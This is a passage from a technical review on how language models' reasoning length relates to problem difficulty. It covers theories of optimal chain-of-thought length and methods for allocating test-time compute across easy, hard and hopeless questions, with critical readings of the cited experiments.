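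A question's position can also matter, although the additivity formula does not include it. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) finds that when questions share a budget, models use progressively less of it on later questions and respond little to how many points each question is worth.

### Training models to be additive

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models more additive. They had a 14B model write eight solutions to each of two questions and to the joined question. From the correct solutions, they chose one for each of the three so that the lengths of the two separate solutions added up as closely as possible to the length of the joined one. They then trained four smaller models on about 3,900 of these solutions. They trained the control models on randomly chosen correct solutions from the same 14B model. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

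| Model | Before training | Random solutions (control) | Additive solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 47.6% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 61.5% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 54.5% | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 59.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% |

The 1.5B model's deviation from additivity fell from 0.53 to 0.31. Its rank correlation on LoRe-Mono also rose, from 0.875 to 0.977, although the training didn't target it.

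The control shows that the gains didn't come only from imitating a stronger model. But it doesn't show that additivity caused the rest, because choosing additive solutions also changes their length. A joined question usually gets fewer tokens than its single questions get in total, so the best match will tend to combine short solutions to the single questions with a long solution to the joined one. The benchmarks consist of single questions, and Zhang and colleagues cut off every answer at 10,240 tokens. A model trained on shorter solutions would reach this limit less often, and could score higher for that reason alone. A control group trained on solutions of the same lengths, but without the additive matching, would help separate the two explanations.

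*ConPress* (2026) instead treats the shortfall as a source of concise reasoning. It collects the short chains that models write when several questions share a prompt, then trains the models to write similar chains for single questions. This cut reasoning tokens by 30% to 60% on challenging benchmarks, with a trade-off between accuracy and savings. The result suggests that many single-question chains are longer than necessary. If so, adding their lengths gives too high a target for the joined question.

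### Growth on problems of known size

A direct test of proportionality needs problems whose number of steps is at least roughly known. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on inputs of 2 to 500 items. The models did four tasks: adding numbers, checking whether brackets match, finding parity, and looking up the item at a given position. The length of correct answers grew as a power of input size, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.89, whereas proportional growth would give an exponent of 1. Doubling the input therefore multiplied the length by only about 1.3 to 1.9.

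For addition, brackets and parity, a Turing machine needs a number of steps at least proportional to the input size, so these results are evidence against the compute law as a description of real models. But linear growth with a fixed overhead could produce the same pattern. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens plus ten per item would go from 1,020 tokens at size 2 to 6,000 at size 500, which looks like an exponent of about 0.3. The lookup task suggests that the overhead is large, since these models took roughly 1,800 to 4,700 tokens to find one item in a list of about 120 numbers. Counting only correct answers may also lower the exponent, if the longest chains on large inputs tend to fail.

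The accuracy law did better. Accuracy declined roughly exponentially with input size, but towards a floor rather than zero. On the brackets task, for example, the floor for the larger models was near 50%, because they could guess between true and false. On the addition task, the gap between accuracy and the floor shrank to 37% of its initial size (the standard measure of exponential decay) at about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

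Other experiments did find linear growth. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's output length rose linearly with the size of problems about logical functions. Output length can also track how hard a problem is for people more closely than how hard it is for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when the model could solve them easily.

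Caldarella and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the length of the model's chain at its first correct answer. Unlike k(x), this length is easy to measure, and it includes any search the model had to do. But like other measures based on chain length, it would make a test of the compute law circular.

Counting Turing machine steps may be the wrong measure, since a transformer can process many items in a single pass. *Reasoning about Reasoning* also tested tasks that count as easy under its theory, such as finding the largest number in a list. A Turing machine has to read the whole list, so k(x) grows with the list's length. The models did this task almost perfectly without reasoning, and with reasoning on, they didn't use more tokens as the list grew.

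## Theories in which accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

The compute law sets a target for how much a model should write but doesn't explain why writing more would lower accuracy. Three theories do, and each implies an optimal length. In the simplest, from *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

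### Easier steps, more chances of error

The theory describes sums such as 1+2+3+4+5+6+7, which contains six additions. A model can work this out in six steps of one addition each, or in two steps of three. In general, a sum has T additions, and the model splits them evenly over N steps. In each step it writes out a sub-question, such as 10+5+6+7, and then the answer. It can go wrong in two ways:

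- **Answering a sub-question wrongly.** The chance of this is T/(NM), so it is proportional to the number of additions in the step. M is the model's capability, roughly the largest number of additions it can do in one step.
- **Writing down the wrong sub-question.** Each token of a sub-question is wrong with probability T/C, because it is harder to pick out the right part of a longer sum. C is the largest problem size that the model's training prepared it for.

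A sub-question with t additions has 2t + 1 tokens (t plus signs and t + 1 numbers), so the N sub-questions have 2T + N tokens in total. The final answer is correct only if all of these tokens and all N sub-answers are correct. The model's accuracy is therefore

A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N, where α = (1 − T/C)^(2T).

The factor α doesn't depend on the number of steps, although it shrinks as the sum gets longer. With more steps, the sub-answers are more likely to all be correct. But each extra step adds one token that could be wrong, because the model has to copy the running total again. The table applies the formula to an invented model with M = 100 and C = 10,000.

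| Steps | Accuracy on 20 additions | Accuracy on 80 additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 10.6% |
| 7 | 74.3% | 11.2% |
| 20 | 72.5% | 10.4% |
| 80 | – | 6.5% |

Accuracy changes little near either peak. On the longer sum, any number of steps from 3 to 20 gives an accuracy within one percentage point of the best.

### How the optimum grows with the problem

To find the peak, set the derivative of ln A(N) to zero. If u = T/(NM) is the error rate of a single sub-answer, this gives

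ln(1 − u) + u/(1 − u) = −ln(1 − T/C).

The exact solution is N* = TZ/(M(Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e). W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which gives the solution w < −1 of we^w = x. Wu and colleagues prove that N* rises with T, as long as T is at most 90% of C, and falls as M rises. The number of additions per step also rises with T.

They don't say how fast N* grows, but the condition above implies that it grows roughly as the square root of T when T is far below C. In that case u is small, so the left side is about u²/2 and the right side about T/C. This gives u ≈ √(2T/C) and N* ≈ √(TC/2)/M. The next term in the expansion of N* is 2T/(3M).

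In the invented model, N* is about 3.3 at T = 20 and 6.9 at T = 80. Quadrupling the number of additions roughly doubles both the optimal number of steps and the number of additions in each step (from 6.1 to 11.7).

The square root depends on the assumption that each token of a sub-question is harder to get right in a longer sum. If the error rate per token were the same for all sums, the optimal u wouldn't depend on T, and N* would be exactly proportional to T.

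### Small transformers and Qwen2.5

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 5 to 9 layers on sums with 12 to 80 additions, keeping only the last digit of each result. A control token specified how many additions the model should do per step, from 1 to 12. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps grew. It peaked at more steps for longer sums and at fewer steps for models with more layers.

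This experiment is strong evidence for a peak because it varies only the length of the chain. But the measured accuracies don't fit the formula. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. According to the formula, going from 5 to 24 steps adds 19 tokens to copy and makes the sub-answers more reliable as a group. For 19 extra tokens to cut accuracy from 96% to 68%, each token would have to be wrong at least 1.8% of the time. The 53 sub-question tokens of the 5-step chain would then all be right at most 38% of the time, far below the measured 96%.

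Longer chains must therefore reduce accuracy more than the formula predicts. One possible reason, which the theory doesn't account for, is that small steps are harder to write correctly. The training loss on sub-question tokens, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, was about three times as high for steps of one addition as for steps of twelve.

Wu and colleagues also tested larger models, from the Qwen2.5 family, on the hardest questions in MATH. They used worked examples of three levels of complexity to get 60 solutions of varied length per question, and counted each line as a step. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. For the 1.5B model, the optimal solution length for a question correlated with its failure rate at 0.57, so failure rate accounts for about a third of the variation in optimal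 length. Four other models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, and results were similar on science and mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark.

These estimates are noisy. The comparison between models used only 30 questions for each model and grouped lengths into bins five lines wide. For the correlations, the bins were two lines wide, so each held few of the 60 solutions, and the most accurate bin may have come out highest by chance. On easy questions, several bins may tie at 100%. If ties go to the shortest bin, these questions will seem to have short optimal lengths even if length doesn't affect accuracy. Qwen2.5 also isn't a reasoning model in the sense that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are, and its solutions were at most a few dozen lines long.

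### How reinforcement learning could find the optimum

Wu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning leads a model to its optimal length, even if the reward depends only on correct answers. They treat each length as an option with a fixed chance of success. If the model picks length i with probability pᵢ and answers correctly at that length with probability Aᵢ, each update changes its preference for that length in proportion to pᵢ(Aᵢ − Ā), where Ā is its current average accuracy. Lengths with above-average accuracy become more likely and the rest less likely, until the model always picks the most accurate one. A model that started below its optimal length would learn to write more, because the process doesn't favour short chains as such.

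The proof assumes that accuracy at each length stays the same during training. In practice, training makes individual steps more reliable, which can change the optimal length. The proof also assumes that the model chooses one length for all questions, so it doesn't show that a model would learn to match length to difficulty.

On sums with 24 additions, reinforcement learning moved a GPT-2 model trained on reasoning chains of mixed lengths towards 5-step chains. These were the most accurate of the lengths shown but also the shortest, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model moved towards them because they were more accurate or because they were shorter. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers also got shorter as it learned to solve programming problems. This fits the theory if its answers were longer than the optimal length to begin with, but the experiment didn't measure the optimal length.

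### Errors without repair

In this theory, the model never notices or corrects a mistake, so a single one makes the final answer wrong. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that checking and backtracking count as ways of splitting a task into steps, but in the formula a checking step can't undo an earlier mistake. If a model can correct its mistakes, extra steps may increase accuracy, and a very long chain won't necessarily fail.

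Evidence on whether models can repair their mistakes is mixed. *Re²* (2026) collected 128 answers to each problem, cut some of them short and had the model continue from the cut. The longer the model had followed a bad start, the worse it did compared with starting afresh, and it rarely recovered. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) looked for backtracking in 6,000 chains that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Chains with correct answers often contained an isolated early correction, while those with wrong answers more often had clusters of serious backtracking near the end. So models do repair some mistakes, although late backtracking may be a sign that the model is stuck rather than the cause of its failure.

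How fast errors accumulate also depends on training. *Through the Valley* (2025) trained small models on examples of long reasoning and tested them on arithmetic. Training on 8,000 examples lengthened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and reduced its accuracy by 30%, but training on 64,000 produced more disciplined reasoning.

The assumption of linear errors is also strong. If the chance of a wrong sub-answer is T/(NM), the expected number of wrong sub-answers is T/M however the model splits the sum. More steps help only because some chains then contain several errors, which leaves more chains with none. Accuracy can therefore never exceed α·exp(−T/M). At T = M, this is at most 37%, even if the model does one addition at a time and copies every token correctly.

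The GPT-2 models didn't follow the linear rule. Under that rule, a step of twelve additions would fail twelve times as often as a step of one, but the training loss on the answers differed between the two by a factor of about 10,000. If the error rate grows as the p-th power of the step size, with p above 1, a similar derivation gives an optimum N* that grows as T^(1−1/p). Fitting a power law to those two losses gives p ≈ 3.7, so N* would grow roughly as T^0.73, faster than the square root of T.

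Wu and colleagues also consider general error rates that fall, at a slowing pace, as the number of steps rises. They prove that accuracy then approaches zero for very long chains, and that the optimal number of steps has a lower bound. This bound rises with T, but that doesn't prove that the optimum does.

### Underfitting and overfitting

Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, explain the peak by analogy with training a neural network, which reduces the network's error through many small, noisy adjustments. Their framework, CoT-Space, treats reasoning as a similar descent through a continuous space of partial solutions, where the "reasoning loss" is the distance from a correct solution. They assign a step size of 1/L to a chain of L steps, and derive from this that the noise σ is proportional to 1/L.

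Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the expected loss, which has two terms that depend on length:

- **Underfitting.** This term is βLσ²d/2, where d is the number of dimensions of the space and β measures how sharply the loss can curve. With σ = 1/L, it becomes βd/(2L), so it shrinks as the chain gets longer. In a short chain, noise throws the model too far off course.
- **Overfitting.** This term grows roughly as √(L log L). A long chain has little noise, so it depends too closely on incidental details of the question.

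The sum of the two terms is smallest at an intermediate length. Gan and colleagues assume that harder tasks have a larger β, which increases this length. They don't say how fast it grows with β, but if we ignore the logarithm and keep the other quantities fixed, it grows as β^(2/3). This rate is hard to test because they don't measure β for any question.

The length that minimises an upper bound may also differ from the length that minimises the actual loss. Although the mathematics is very different, this theory makes much the same assumption as Wu and colleagues' theory about whether a model repairs its errors. To derive the underfitting term, the proof assumes that random deviations add up from step to step, so later reasoning doesn't correct them.

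Gan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on GSM8K and on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. The length the model settled on rose steadily with difficulty, and five training algorithms led to similar lengths on the same task. But Gan and colleagues assumed that the settled length was optimal and did not compare accuracy at different lengths. Their results therefore show that trained models write more on harder sets of questions, and support the theory only if training finds the optimal length.

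### Choosing among possible answers

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) models answering a question as choosing one of K possible answers (N in the paper's notation). A chain of thought replaces this one large choice with a sequence of smaller ones. For example, six successive choices among ten options each can pick out one of a million answers.

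The theory starts from the error rate of a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of m classes. Under the theory, this rate scales as m^(2/d)·D^(−1/d), where D is the number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs (the number of independent directions in which they vary). Adding classes increases the error in two ways, each contributing a factor of m^(1/d). Each class has fewer examples, so a new input is further from the nearest example of its class. The classes are also closer together, so the model has to distinguish inputs that are more alike.

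The optimal length follows in three steps:

1. If the model makes n choices with m options each, and every sequence of choices leads to a different answer, then K = m^n.
2. The chance of at least one wrong choice is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is proportional to n·m^(2/d).
3. For a fixed K, this sum is smallest when m = e^(d/2), which gives an optimal number of choices n* = (2/d) ln K.

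Suppose d = 6 and there are a million possible answers. The sum in step 2 is 100 for a single choice, about 12.6 for five choices among 16 options each, and about 25 for twenty choices between two options each. Splitting the task into a few steps greatly reduces errors, but beyond some point further splitting adds more errors than it removes. With fewer than 64 possible answers, the model does best when it chooses in a single step.

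Nadgir and colleagues test this on small transformers that determine whether a variable is true or false by following a path through a tree. They lengthened the paths without changing the answers. This lowered accuracy when each node had few branches but could raise it when each had many, as the theory predicts.

They also gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five different instructions, ranging from showing only the important steps to checking every step twice. Its error on GSM8K and MATH-500 was lowest at intermediate lengths. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern on most AIME problems, but not clearly on the hardest group. The researchers chose the boundaries between groups to get the clearest signal, which weakens this evidence. They say the results on real models don't prove an optimum exists. The instructions also changed what the models did, not just how much they wrote.

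Nadgir and colleagues criticise Wu and colleagues' theory for relying on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty, whereas their own theory uses general scaling laws. They also dispute that difficulty is the same as reasoning length. In their theory, the maximum gain from a chain of thought over a direct answer depends on K and d, not on the number of steps in the original task.

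They also make the strong assumptions that every choice has the same dimension and the same amount of training data, and that the model can always tell which next steps are plausible. The optimum again minimises an upper bound on the error, and that bound does not allow for the model correcting its mistakes. They say that d may be difficult to estimate for a specific real task, so the formula rarely gives a usable number of steps.

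### Stronger models and shorter chains

All three theories imply that stronger models need shorter chains, but for different reasons. In Wu and colleagues' theory, a stronger model can do more in each step. In Gan and colleagues' theory, a larger model is more sensitive to the details of a question, so it overfits sooner. In Nadgir and colleagues' theory, a larger model captures more of the relevant dimensions of the input, which raises the effective value of d and lowers (2/d) ln K.

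But in Wu and colleagues' formula, this holds only if "stronger" means a higher M. The optimum is roughly proportional to √C/M, so a model trained to handle problems four times as large, with the same M, would have an optimum twice as long. They treat C as unrelated to model size because their smallest and largest GPT-2 models wrote sub-questions about equally well. A model with both a higher C and a higher M could need longer or shorter chains.

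Several measurements are consistent with the claim. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, larger models within the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families settled at shorter lengths. *When2Think* (2026) finds that reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters used more tokens than 7B models on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It also finds that 32B versions of Olmo 3 were more accurate than 7B versions while using fewer tokens.

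Comparisons between companies' models show a similar pattern. On the puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 was the most accurate model at every level of difficulty and used the fewest tokens, while Kimi K2 used the most without doing better. *OckBench* (2025) reports that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved many more mathematics problems with low token counts than Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which often wrote very long answers. These companies train their models differently, so capability may not explain the differences in length.

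Laber and colleagues found no such trend in the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Doubling the number of parameters let a model typically handle sums about 1.6 times as large. But model size hardly affected the length of correct answers or how fast that length grew with problem size. Distillation may have trained all the models to imitate R1's response lengths, whatever their own optimal lengths were.

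Nearly all of these studies measure how much models write, not the length at which they are most accurate. A stronger model may write less just because it wastes fewer words. Wu and colleagues' comparisons of accuracy at different lengths are better evidence, but they cover only small transformers and ordinary chat models.

Even if stronger models need fewer steps, the questions that take one model more steps may also take other models more. Caldarella and colleagues find a moderately high rank correlation between models in the reasoning length at which they first reach the correct answer, so this length depends partly on the question.

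### Linear, square-root and logarithmic growth

The compute law and two of the theories above give different growth rates, but they also measure difficulty differently and count different things.

| Source | Measure of difficulty | What grows | Growth | If difficulty quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fewest primitive steps, k | Tokens | Linear | Four times as many tokens |
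| Wu and colleagues | Additions, T | Steps | Roughly square root | About twice as many steps |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Possible answers, K | Choices | Logarithmic | (2/d) ln 4 more choices |

The linear and square-root claims conflict less than they seem to, because in Wu and colleagues' theory the steps also get longer as the sum grows. The optimal chain for the invented model has 2T + 2N* tokens, counting sub-questions and answers, or about 47 for 20 additions and 174 for 80. Four times as many additions therefore take 3.7 times as many tokens, which is close to proportional growth.

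An optimum that grows logarithmically in K can also grow linearly in the number of successive choices a task requires. If a task requires k choices with m options each, K is m^k and the optimum is k·(2/d) ln m, which is proportional to k when m and d are fixed.

But the theories' predictions differ for some tasks. Wu and colleagues' sums have ten possible answers, because the models keep only the last digit. If K is the number of possible final answers, the logarithmic formula gives the same optimal length for 12 additions as for 80. The GPT-2 models' optimal length rose with the number of additions, which is evidence against using K alone as the measure of difficulty.

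Token counts from current models don't show the length at which accuracy peaks. *OckBench* finds that token use in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini rose linearly or faster with difficulty, while Gemini 3 Flash's use jumped to its limit of about 64,000 tokens.

Failure rates aren't enough to determine how fast the optimal number of steps grows either, although the evidence from Qwen2.5 relies on them. When the invented model uses its optimal number of steps, it fails on 25% of sums with 20 additions and 89% of sums with 80. For longer sums, the failure rate could rise by at most 11 more percentage points, while the optimal number of steps would keep rising.

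The choice of measure can change which of two questions gets the longer chain. A composer's birthplace could be any of thousands of towns, but finding it takes hardly any steps. The parity of a long string takes many steps to compute, though there are only two possible answers. Taken literally, the logarithmic formula gives the longer chain to the birthplace question, while the linear and square-root formulas give it to the parity question.

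## Dividing a limited budget among easy, hard and hopeless questions

Someone with many questions and a limited budget has to decide how much compute to give each one. Knowing the optimal length of a chain isn't enough, because that length doesn't account for the compute used. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* found that reasoning models don't ration a shared budget well unaided. The standard rule is to give the next unit of compute to the question where the marginal gain is largest. When the units are separate attempts at a question, the number of attempts under this rule rises with difficulty up to a point, then falls, reaching zero for the hardest questions.

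### The gain from one more attempt

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p in each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect verifier picks out a correct answer if there is one. The first k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Attempt k + 1 helps only if it succeeds after all the earlier attempts have failed, so its marginal gain is p(1 − p)^k.

For a given k, this gain is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). The first attempt therefore adds most on the easiest question, but the tenth adds most on a question with a 10% pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed). On an easier question, one of the first nine attempts has probably succeeded already, and on a harder one the tenth will probably fail too.

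Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each attempt uses compute worth 0.01. Another attempt is then worthwhile if it adds at least 0.01 to the expected value. At a pass rate of 0.5, the sixth attempt adds about 0.016 and the seventh about 0.008, so the best number of attempts is six.

| Pass rate | Best number of attempts | Chance of a correct answer | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 99% | 0.97 |
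| 0.5 | 6 | 98% | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 90% | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 51% | 0.16 |
| 0.011 | 9 | 9% | 0.005 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The best number of attempts peaks at 37, for questions with a pass rate of about 2.7%. Which questions count as hopeless depends on the cost of an attempt. If an attempt cost 0.001 instead, the best number for the question with a 0.5% pass rate would be 322.

When the budget is fixed, the best policy is to give each successive attempt to the question where it would help most. This works because each further attempt on a question helps no more than the one before, so a small gain is never followed by a larger one. The rule applies to whole attempts of any length, but not to the tokens within an attempt, because gains can grow before they shrink within a single chain of reasoning.

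*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to language models. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) traces the underlying principle to older work on other problems, including a 1957 result on how to distribute search effort.

### Stopping at the first success

In the table, the number of attempts is fixed in advance. If the verifier instead checks each answer as it arrives, attempt k + 1 happens only if the first k failed. Its expected cost falls to 0.01(1 − p)^k, while its expected gain is still p(1 − p)^k. Another attempt is therefore worth making whenever p is above 0.01, no matter how many have failed. The question with a pass rate of 0.02 is now worth attempting until an answer is correct, which takes 50 attempts on average. So is the one at 0.011, which takes about 91, but the one at 0.005 is still not worth attempting.

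This calculation requires knowing p, which is unknown in practice, but each failure is evidence that a question may be hopeless. Suppose a question is equally likely to have a pass rate of 50% or zero. After six failures, the chance that the model can solve it is 1 in 65. A seventh attempt would succeed with a probability of about 0.8%, which is too low to justify the compute, so the model should stop after six.

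### Choosing a method by difficulty

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) conducted the best-known early study of difficulty and test-time compute, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2, which was not a reasoning model, on 500 problems from MATH. They sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal bins by pass rate. For each bin, they looked for the best way to use a given number of generations (sampled answers). They chose the method on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

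One comparison was between two ways of using a process reward model, a verifier that scores every step of a solution. Best-of-N samples N complete solutions and picks an answer by their scores. Beam search applies the verifier during the solution:

1. Sample N possible first steps and score them.
2. Keep the best N/M of them, where M is the beam width.
3. Sample M next steps from each one kept, which again gives N partial solutions.
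4. Repeat until the solutions are complete, then choose among them as in best-of-N.

On the two easiest bins, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew from 4 to 256 generations. Snell and colleagues think it was exploiting flaws in the verifier. In some cases it produced repetitive, empty steps, or solutions only one or two steps long. On the third and fourth bins, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, because guidance at each step helped the model reach answers it rarely produced alone. On the hardest bin, no method made much progress.

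Snell and colleagues also compared independent attempts with a sequence of revisions. They trained the model to revise by showing it up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The trained model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they used a verifier or a vote to choose from the whole sequence. With 128 generations, the model did best on easy questions when it used them all for revisions, and on harder questions when it mixed revisions with independent attempts. Perhaps this is because a first answer to an easy question usually needs only a small correction, while a hard question may need a different approach.

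Choosing the method based on each question's difficulty saved up to three quarters of the compute. With search, 16 generations nearly matched best-of-N with 64, and with revisions, 64 generations beat 256 independent attempts.

This result doesn't show that harder questions should get more compute, because each comparison gave every question the same number of generations and varied only the method. The saving also excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty. That estimate took 2,048 samples per question, which is eight times the largest search budget and 128 times the budget of 16. Snell and colleagues also tested a version that binned questions by the verifier's scores, without needing the correct answers. It did nearly as well at low budgets, but it used the same 2,048 samples. They note that some of these samples could also serve as attempts at the question, and they leave estimates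 that need less compute to later work.

### More attempts or a larger model

Snell and colleagues also compared the small model, using the best method for each bin, with a model about 14 times as large that answered each question once. They gave both models the same total compute for training and use. The larger model takes about 14 times as much compute to train and run, so the small model can use the difference for extra attempts. If D is the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens the model will generate in use, the small model's compute per question can increase by a factor of 14 + 3 × 13 × D.

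This factor is about 258 when the model generates 0.16 tokens at inference for every training token, but only about 16 when it generates 22. The small model did better on easy and medium questions or when it would generate few tokens at inference, while the larger model did better on the hardest questions or when inference use was heavy. The larger model was given no extra attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how the two would compare if both used the best method.

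### Later tests with reasoning models

Later work confirms that the best method depends on the question and the model, but not always in the way Snell and colleagues found. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight models, six of them reasoning models, on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. No method was best in every case. Wider beam search left accuracy flat or reduced it, even for the reasoning models that benefited from long chains of reasoning on hard problems. This isn't a direct test of the earlier result, because the search kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability and didn't use a separate verifier.

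They also found that the best way to choose among several chains can depend on difficulty. On problems of above-median difficulty, 45% of Qwen3-32B's longer chains were right, compared with 22% of its shorter ones. On easier problems, 63% of its longer chains were right, compared with 75% of its shorter ones. DeepSeek-R1's shorter chains were right more often on both groups of problems.

The advantage of revisions on easy questions may not carry over either. *ParaThinker* (2025) reports that exploring several reasoning paths uses a token budget better than extending a single one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models up to four times the usual token allowance to criticise and revise their answers. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80% (two more right answers),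 while Qwen3-Next's fell from 51.7% to 50% (one fewer).

Yang and colleagues count every call against the budget, including those that choose among candidates, and find that the choice matters as much as the extra attempts. Five low-cost models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems. When the model judged its own three programs, 376 of the 500 final submissions were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most of the problem's public examples gave 453 correct submissions and cost 12% to 49% less. Part of the difference arose because the model's judging sometimes returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions at no extra cost.

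Their comparison with a stronger model also limits how widely the earlier result about the 14-times-larger model applies. On mathematics, the best low-cost configuration reached 86.7% at 17.6 cents per problem, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95% at 10.3 cents with a single answer. On programming, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Opus by 99% to 93%, but in a single attempt.

Extra attempts still help little with the hardest questions. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems, solving each additional one through independent attempts often takes exponentially more compute. It concludes that further progress requires using more compute for each answer.

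### Whether harder questions should get more

Bae tested a common rule from published work for dividing a budget among questions, which gives each question enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. The test used thousands of stored answers per question from older models, allowed an average of 16 attempts per question, and gave the rule the true pass rates. The table shows how much the best possible allocation improved on equal attempts for every question, and how much of that improvement the rule achieved. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

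| Questions and model | Average pass rate | Best possible gain (points) | Share the rule achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% |

The rule works when the model can solve most of the questions, because the hard ones are then still worth extra attempts. When most are nearly hopeless, it can't distinguish hard questions from hopeless ones. For a 95% chance of success, a question with a 2% pass rate needs 149 attempts and one with a 0.1% pass rate needs almost 3,000, so both hit the cap and get the same number. The best allocation moves attempts from the 0.1% question to the 2% question.

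In a survey of 221 papers on allocating compute, Bae found at least 13 whose methods give the hardest questions the most attempts without reducing the number for hopeless ones. Most of the other papers allocate something other than attempts, such as reasoning length. The experiments used no frontier reasoning models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

### The bandit allocator

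In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler has to decide which machine to play next while still learning how often each one pays out. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, treat each question as a machine and each attempt as a play. Their basic method has four steps:

1. Put every question on an active list.
2. Generate one new answer to each question on the list and score it with a verifier.
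3. Remove a question once one of its answers scores above a threshold.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the list is empty.

The bandit method provably solves every question with high probability in a total number of attempts roughly proportional to the sum of 1/p over the questions, where p is a question's pass rate. No method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Giving each of n questions the same number of attempts takes a total of at least about n times the largest 1/p. Suppose 99 questions have a pass rate of 50% and one has a pass rate of 1%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bandit method needs 99 × 2 + 100 = 298 attempts, while equal allocation needs 100 × 100 = 10,000.

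The theorem assumes an exact verifier and no hopeless questions. A single question with a pass rate of zero makes both totals infinite. The basic method takes unsolved questions in turn rather than choosing between them, so the theorem measures the benefit of stopping once a question is solved. Bae shows that taking unsolved questions in turn is the best policy if nothing known in advance distinguishes them.

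The largest measured gains are in coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the attempts. With an average of eight attempts per question, the bandit method raised Llama-3.1-8B's coverage of MATH-500 by 11.1 percentage points over equal allocation. But coverage counts a question as solved even if the system submits a wrong answer. When the system had to submit a single answer, the gains on MATH-500 were 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.5 for a smaller Llama model and 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning on.

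For Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, Zuo and Zhu replaced the verifier with a vote and stopped sampling answers to a question once enough of them agreed. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 rose by 3.3 points, which is one problem. The gains are larger where a computer can check answers exactly. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 10 points with an average of eight attempts per question. Equal allocation required four times as many attempts to match that result.

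The basic method can't distinguish hard questions from hopeless ones, so it wastes attempts when many are hopeless. To test this, Zuo and Zhu selected the MATH-500 questions that a small Llama model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. The basic method did poorly on them, while a version that gives more attempts to questions with more varied answers did much better. The hopeless questions often led to incomplete or badly formatted answers, which this version counted as having little variety. Answer variety may not be as useful a signal with stronger models that give well-formed but wrong answers.

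Verifier errors can also remove the benefit of choosing well among unsolved questions. In Bae's tests on hard questions, a verifier that accepted 2% of wrong answers cut the gain from an informed choice by about 40%, and one that accepted 5% nearly eliminated it. The verifier checked so many wrong answers that it soon accepted one for most of the hopeless questions, which removed them from the list. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did little harm, since a later attempt could produce another correct one.

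### The constrained-optimisation allocator

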